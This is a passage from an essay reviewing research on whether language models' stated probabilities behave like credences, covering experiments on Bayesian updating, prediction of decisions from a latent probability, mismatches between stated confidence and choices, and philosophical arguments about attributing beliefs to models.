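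Medical records avoid this problem, since each patient either has the disease or does not. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) showed seven models some of a patient's measurements, recorded the token probability of a diabetes diagnosis, and then revealed the remaining measurements and recorded it again. They also asked the models for the likelihoods that Bayes' theorem requires, and used these to calculate what the second probability should have been. The calculated and actual figures typically differed by about 0.24 for the most consistent model and 0.5 for the least. For six of the seven models, the probability based on all the measurements predicted the diagnosis worse than the one based on only some of them. A probability that becomes less accurate as evidence comes in is a poor candidate for a credence, whether or not it coheres with the model's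 other probabilities.

These models answered with a single letter and had no chance to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models without reasoning generally violate Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models can apply it exactly and stay consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. The exact results come from ProteinWorld, a set of puzzles about fictional proteins. Models can't have memorized the answers, but the puzzles also supply the starting probabilities and the rules that link proteins to measurements. Solving them shows that a model can calculate, as models did on Potash's problems that stated every number, but not that its own opinions about a bridge or a patient respond to evidence.

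### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder compare a model's probabilities with its choices. Their cases include a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, a player in the game Werewolf who may be a werewolf, and a social science experiment whose result the model must forecast. For each case, they ask a model 16 questions in separate conversations. One asks for a numerical probability, two ask for a judgment on a five-step scale, and 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

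Twelve of the decisions come with explicit stakes. For example, a bet might gain 9 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise, which makes it worth taking if the probability of disease is at least 10 percent. Two other questions present the same problem in different words. One gives a 10 percent threshold, and the other treats a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

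Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they call z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The stated probability scatters around z. The chance of a "yes" to each decision rises with z according to

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where β is positive, and α and β are the same for every case but differ between questions. They estimate these constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they infer z from the three answers about probability and use it to predict the 13 decisions, or infer it from the decisions and predict the other three answers.

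They did this for nine models, with 500 cases in each of the three domains. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two domains and two ways of presenting the stakes, then tested them on the third domain and the third way of presenting the stakes.

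In the best models, the stated probability alone recovers over 90 percent of this predictive power. So, at least in these domains, a user who asks one of these models for a probability gets most of the information that its answers to the other questions would give.

### How the method treats incoherence

Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a player is a werewolf but turns down a bet that would win 2 points if she is and lose 1 if she isn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 33 percent, so the two answers conflict. On the latent-variable approach, the refusal may be an accident, since the chance of a "yes" is seldom exactly 1. Or the model may regularly demand better odds when a decision is presented as a bet, which a different α can represent. Smolin and Wilder found such shifts in weaker models but very little shift in the strongest, whose decisions changed close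 to the thresholds in their instructions. On either explanation, the conflict arises from how the model expresses its belief, as in the accounts of human judgment on which noise distorts coherent credences.

This treatment assumes that the belief is coherent. It takes z as the probability of the disease, which fixes the probability of no disease at 1 − z. None of the 16 questions asks about that second probability, so a model that would give 0.7 to the disease and 0.6 to no disease could do very well in this study. Adding a second hidden number did not test coherence either, because all the answers were still about the same event. The results show that one number summarises a capable model's answers about the disease, but they leave open whether that number fits the answers it would give about no disease.

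A researcher could test whether the two reports reflect a single credence by offering the model the ferry pass, which saves $200 if the bridge stays shut, at various prices. The pass is worth $60 to an agent guided by 0.7 for reopening, $120 to one guided by 0.6 for closure, and $90 to one whose credence in closure is really 0.45. The researcher would describe the risk as "the bridge may not reopen" in half of the conversations and as "the bridge may reopen" in the others. If the model pays up to $90 under both descriptions, then 0.7 and 0.6 are distorted reports of a single credence. If it pays up to $60 under one description and $120 under the other, its choices are as incoherent as its reports. An observer could still predict those choices by attributing to the model a credence of 0.7 in reopening and 0.6 in closure. On a view that ascribes credences because they predict behaviour, that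 would be a reason to ascribe these two despite their incoherence.

Some disagreement between conversations may also come from opinions that the model forms along the way. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from ones that followed different reasoning. If a model says 0.7 after thinking about new steel and, in another conversation, 0.6 for closure after thinking about the contractor's debts, it may be accurately reporting the opinion it formed each time.

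### When stated probabilities and choices come apart

If a stated probability is the credence behind a choice, it should include all the information about the outcome that the choice relies on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test this without assuming anything about the model's preferences. If the stated probability includes all that information, then among patients to whom a model gives a 30 percent chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses as ill should have the disease no more often than the rest. If they have it more often, the model used information in its diagnosis that it left out of the stated probability.

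All four models failed this test on all four medical tasks. Knowing a model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. A second test checks whether choices shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises. This shift was clear in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly absent in one.

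Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence, using the law of total probability. The models' answers were usually far more inconsistent than those of a statistical program trained on the real figures, and the models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this one. The researchers had expected this, since an agent can act on degrees of belief that don't form a valid probability distribution. Their finding is a direct reason not to use coherence to judge whether a model's numbers guide what it does.

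In other experiments, models' choices match their stated probabilities much less closely. Pal and colleagues asked models how likely various future events were, then told them the odds on a prediction market and invited them to bet. At most 79 percent of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and for the GPT models they tested the figure was less than half. Yet when the researchers changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, the models mostly bet on the same side as before. So something fairly stable other than the stated probabilities was guiding the bets.

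Deference to the market could explain the mismatches between the models' bets and their earlier probabilities, but only if the models deferred almost completely. The market's odds are evidence that the models didn't have when they gave their probabilities, and the prompt described the market as fair. A forecaster who adopts the market's figure has no reason to prefer either side, so her bets needn't match her earlier opinion. But one who moves only part of the way towards the market's figure should still bet on the same side as before.

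Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models a simpler choice between answering a question and abstaining. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned none, and an error lost λ points. Someone whose confidence in her answer is c expects to score c − (1 − c)λ by answering, so she should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 points and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

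The models answered nearly everything, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 0.51, so with penalties of 10 or more it should have abstained almost every time. Its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence in only 19 percent of cases. When Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the model's stated confidence to decide when it should answer, its average score, as a fraction of the penalty scale, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model didn't act on. Telling the models to use their confidence made little difference.

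The model would still have answered every question if its probabilities had been perfectly coherent. But its failure to abstain is only weak evidence that it had no credences. Points in an imaginary game may not affect its choices, or its training may have made it answer whenever someone asks a question. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study did adjust their decisions to the stakes, although those decisions concerned patients and werewolves, not whether to answer.

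A similar gap appears between internal states and actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy, from the activations of three open-weight models. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five comparisons. Yet the best response to the probes' estimates would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 percent of games, and pushing the activations towards a different belief changed the models' moves only slightly. Over long games, the internal estimates also drifted away from what Bayes' theorem requires. The probes pick out the most accurate information available in the activations, which may not be what the model uses to choose its moves.

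*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* looks at the reasons a model gives instead of its probabilities. Eight versions of four models chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment. Each option was better in at least one respect. The researchers fitted a weight for each attribute to each model's choices on 400 problems, and these weights correctly predicted 80.4 percent of choices on 100 new ones. But the attribute a model named as most important was the one with the most influence, according to the weights, only 61.0 percent of the time.

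Some of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes. To see which attribute mattered, the researchers deleted one at a time in 314 cases of disagreement. Deleting the attribute identified by the weights changed the model's choice in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named. A model's account of its own decision can therefore be less accurate than one inferred from its behaviour. This gives some support to the idea that incoherent reports may come from a more orderly state. However, the researchers didn't ask for probabilities, and the weights look more like preferences than credences, since they describe how much a model favours safety over efficacy when it already knows both drugs' ratings.

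### What successful prediction supports

In the blog post *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder defends attributing beliefs to a system when doing so helps an observer predict what it will do. Wilder adds that the predictions must come from treating the system as at least roughly rational, with beliefs that fit its information and choices that fit its beliefs. Predictability alone is not enough, because many predictable things have no beliefs. Without some standard of rationality, an observer could also explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. Since the argument requires only rough rationality, a model that breaks the probability axioms can still qualify as having beliefs.

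A simple medical calculator is a problem for the argument. It could compute a patient's risk of kidney disease, print it and recommend screening whenever the risk exceeded a given threshold. One number would perfectly predict all its outputs, through the same process that Wilder describes, yet few people would say that the calculator has a credence about the patient. Someone who defines belief by its predictive value can reply that the calculator handles only one kind of question, whereas a language model's answers fit together across questions about kidneys, werewolves and experiments. Someone who thinks that belief requires more will regard z as a useful summary, like the epicycles that astronomers once used to predict the positions of the planets. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Yamin and colleagues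 similarly say that passing their tests is closer to failing to refute the reported belief than to proving it.

Sceptics usually propose instead that a model only reproduces patterns in text. People who write that a patient is probably ill tend to go on to recommend a test, so a model that imitates them will produce numbers and decisions that fit together. This explanation can compete with attributing a credence only if it predicts equally well. An observer who knows a model's stated probability that a player is a werewolf can predict whether the model will accept a bet at 4 to 1 on a game transcript that nobody has written about. "It reproduces patterns in text" doesn't yield that prediction until someone specifies which patterns. If the specification is "text in which the decision fits the probability of the event", the explanation has the same structure as the one it was meant to replace.

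Text imitation explains a model's answers better than a credence does when irrelevant wording changes them. For example, a remark about a gut feeling of about 70 percent made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. A system that imitates text would drift towards a figure it had just read, while a single credence about the event gives no reason to expect this. But irrelevant figures also influence people's estimates, so a sceptic who relies on this result needs a further reason to treat the model differently from people.
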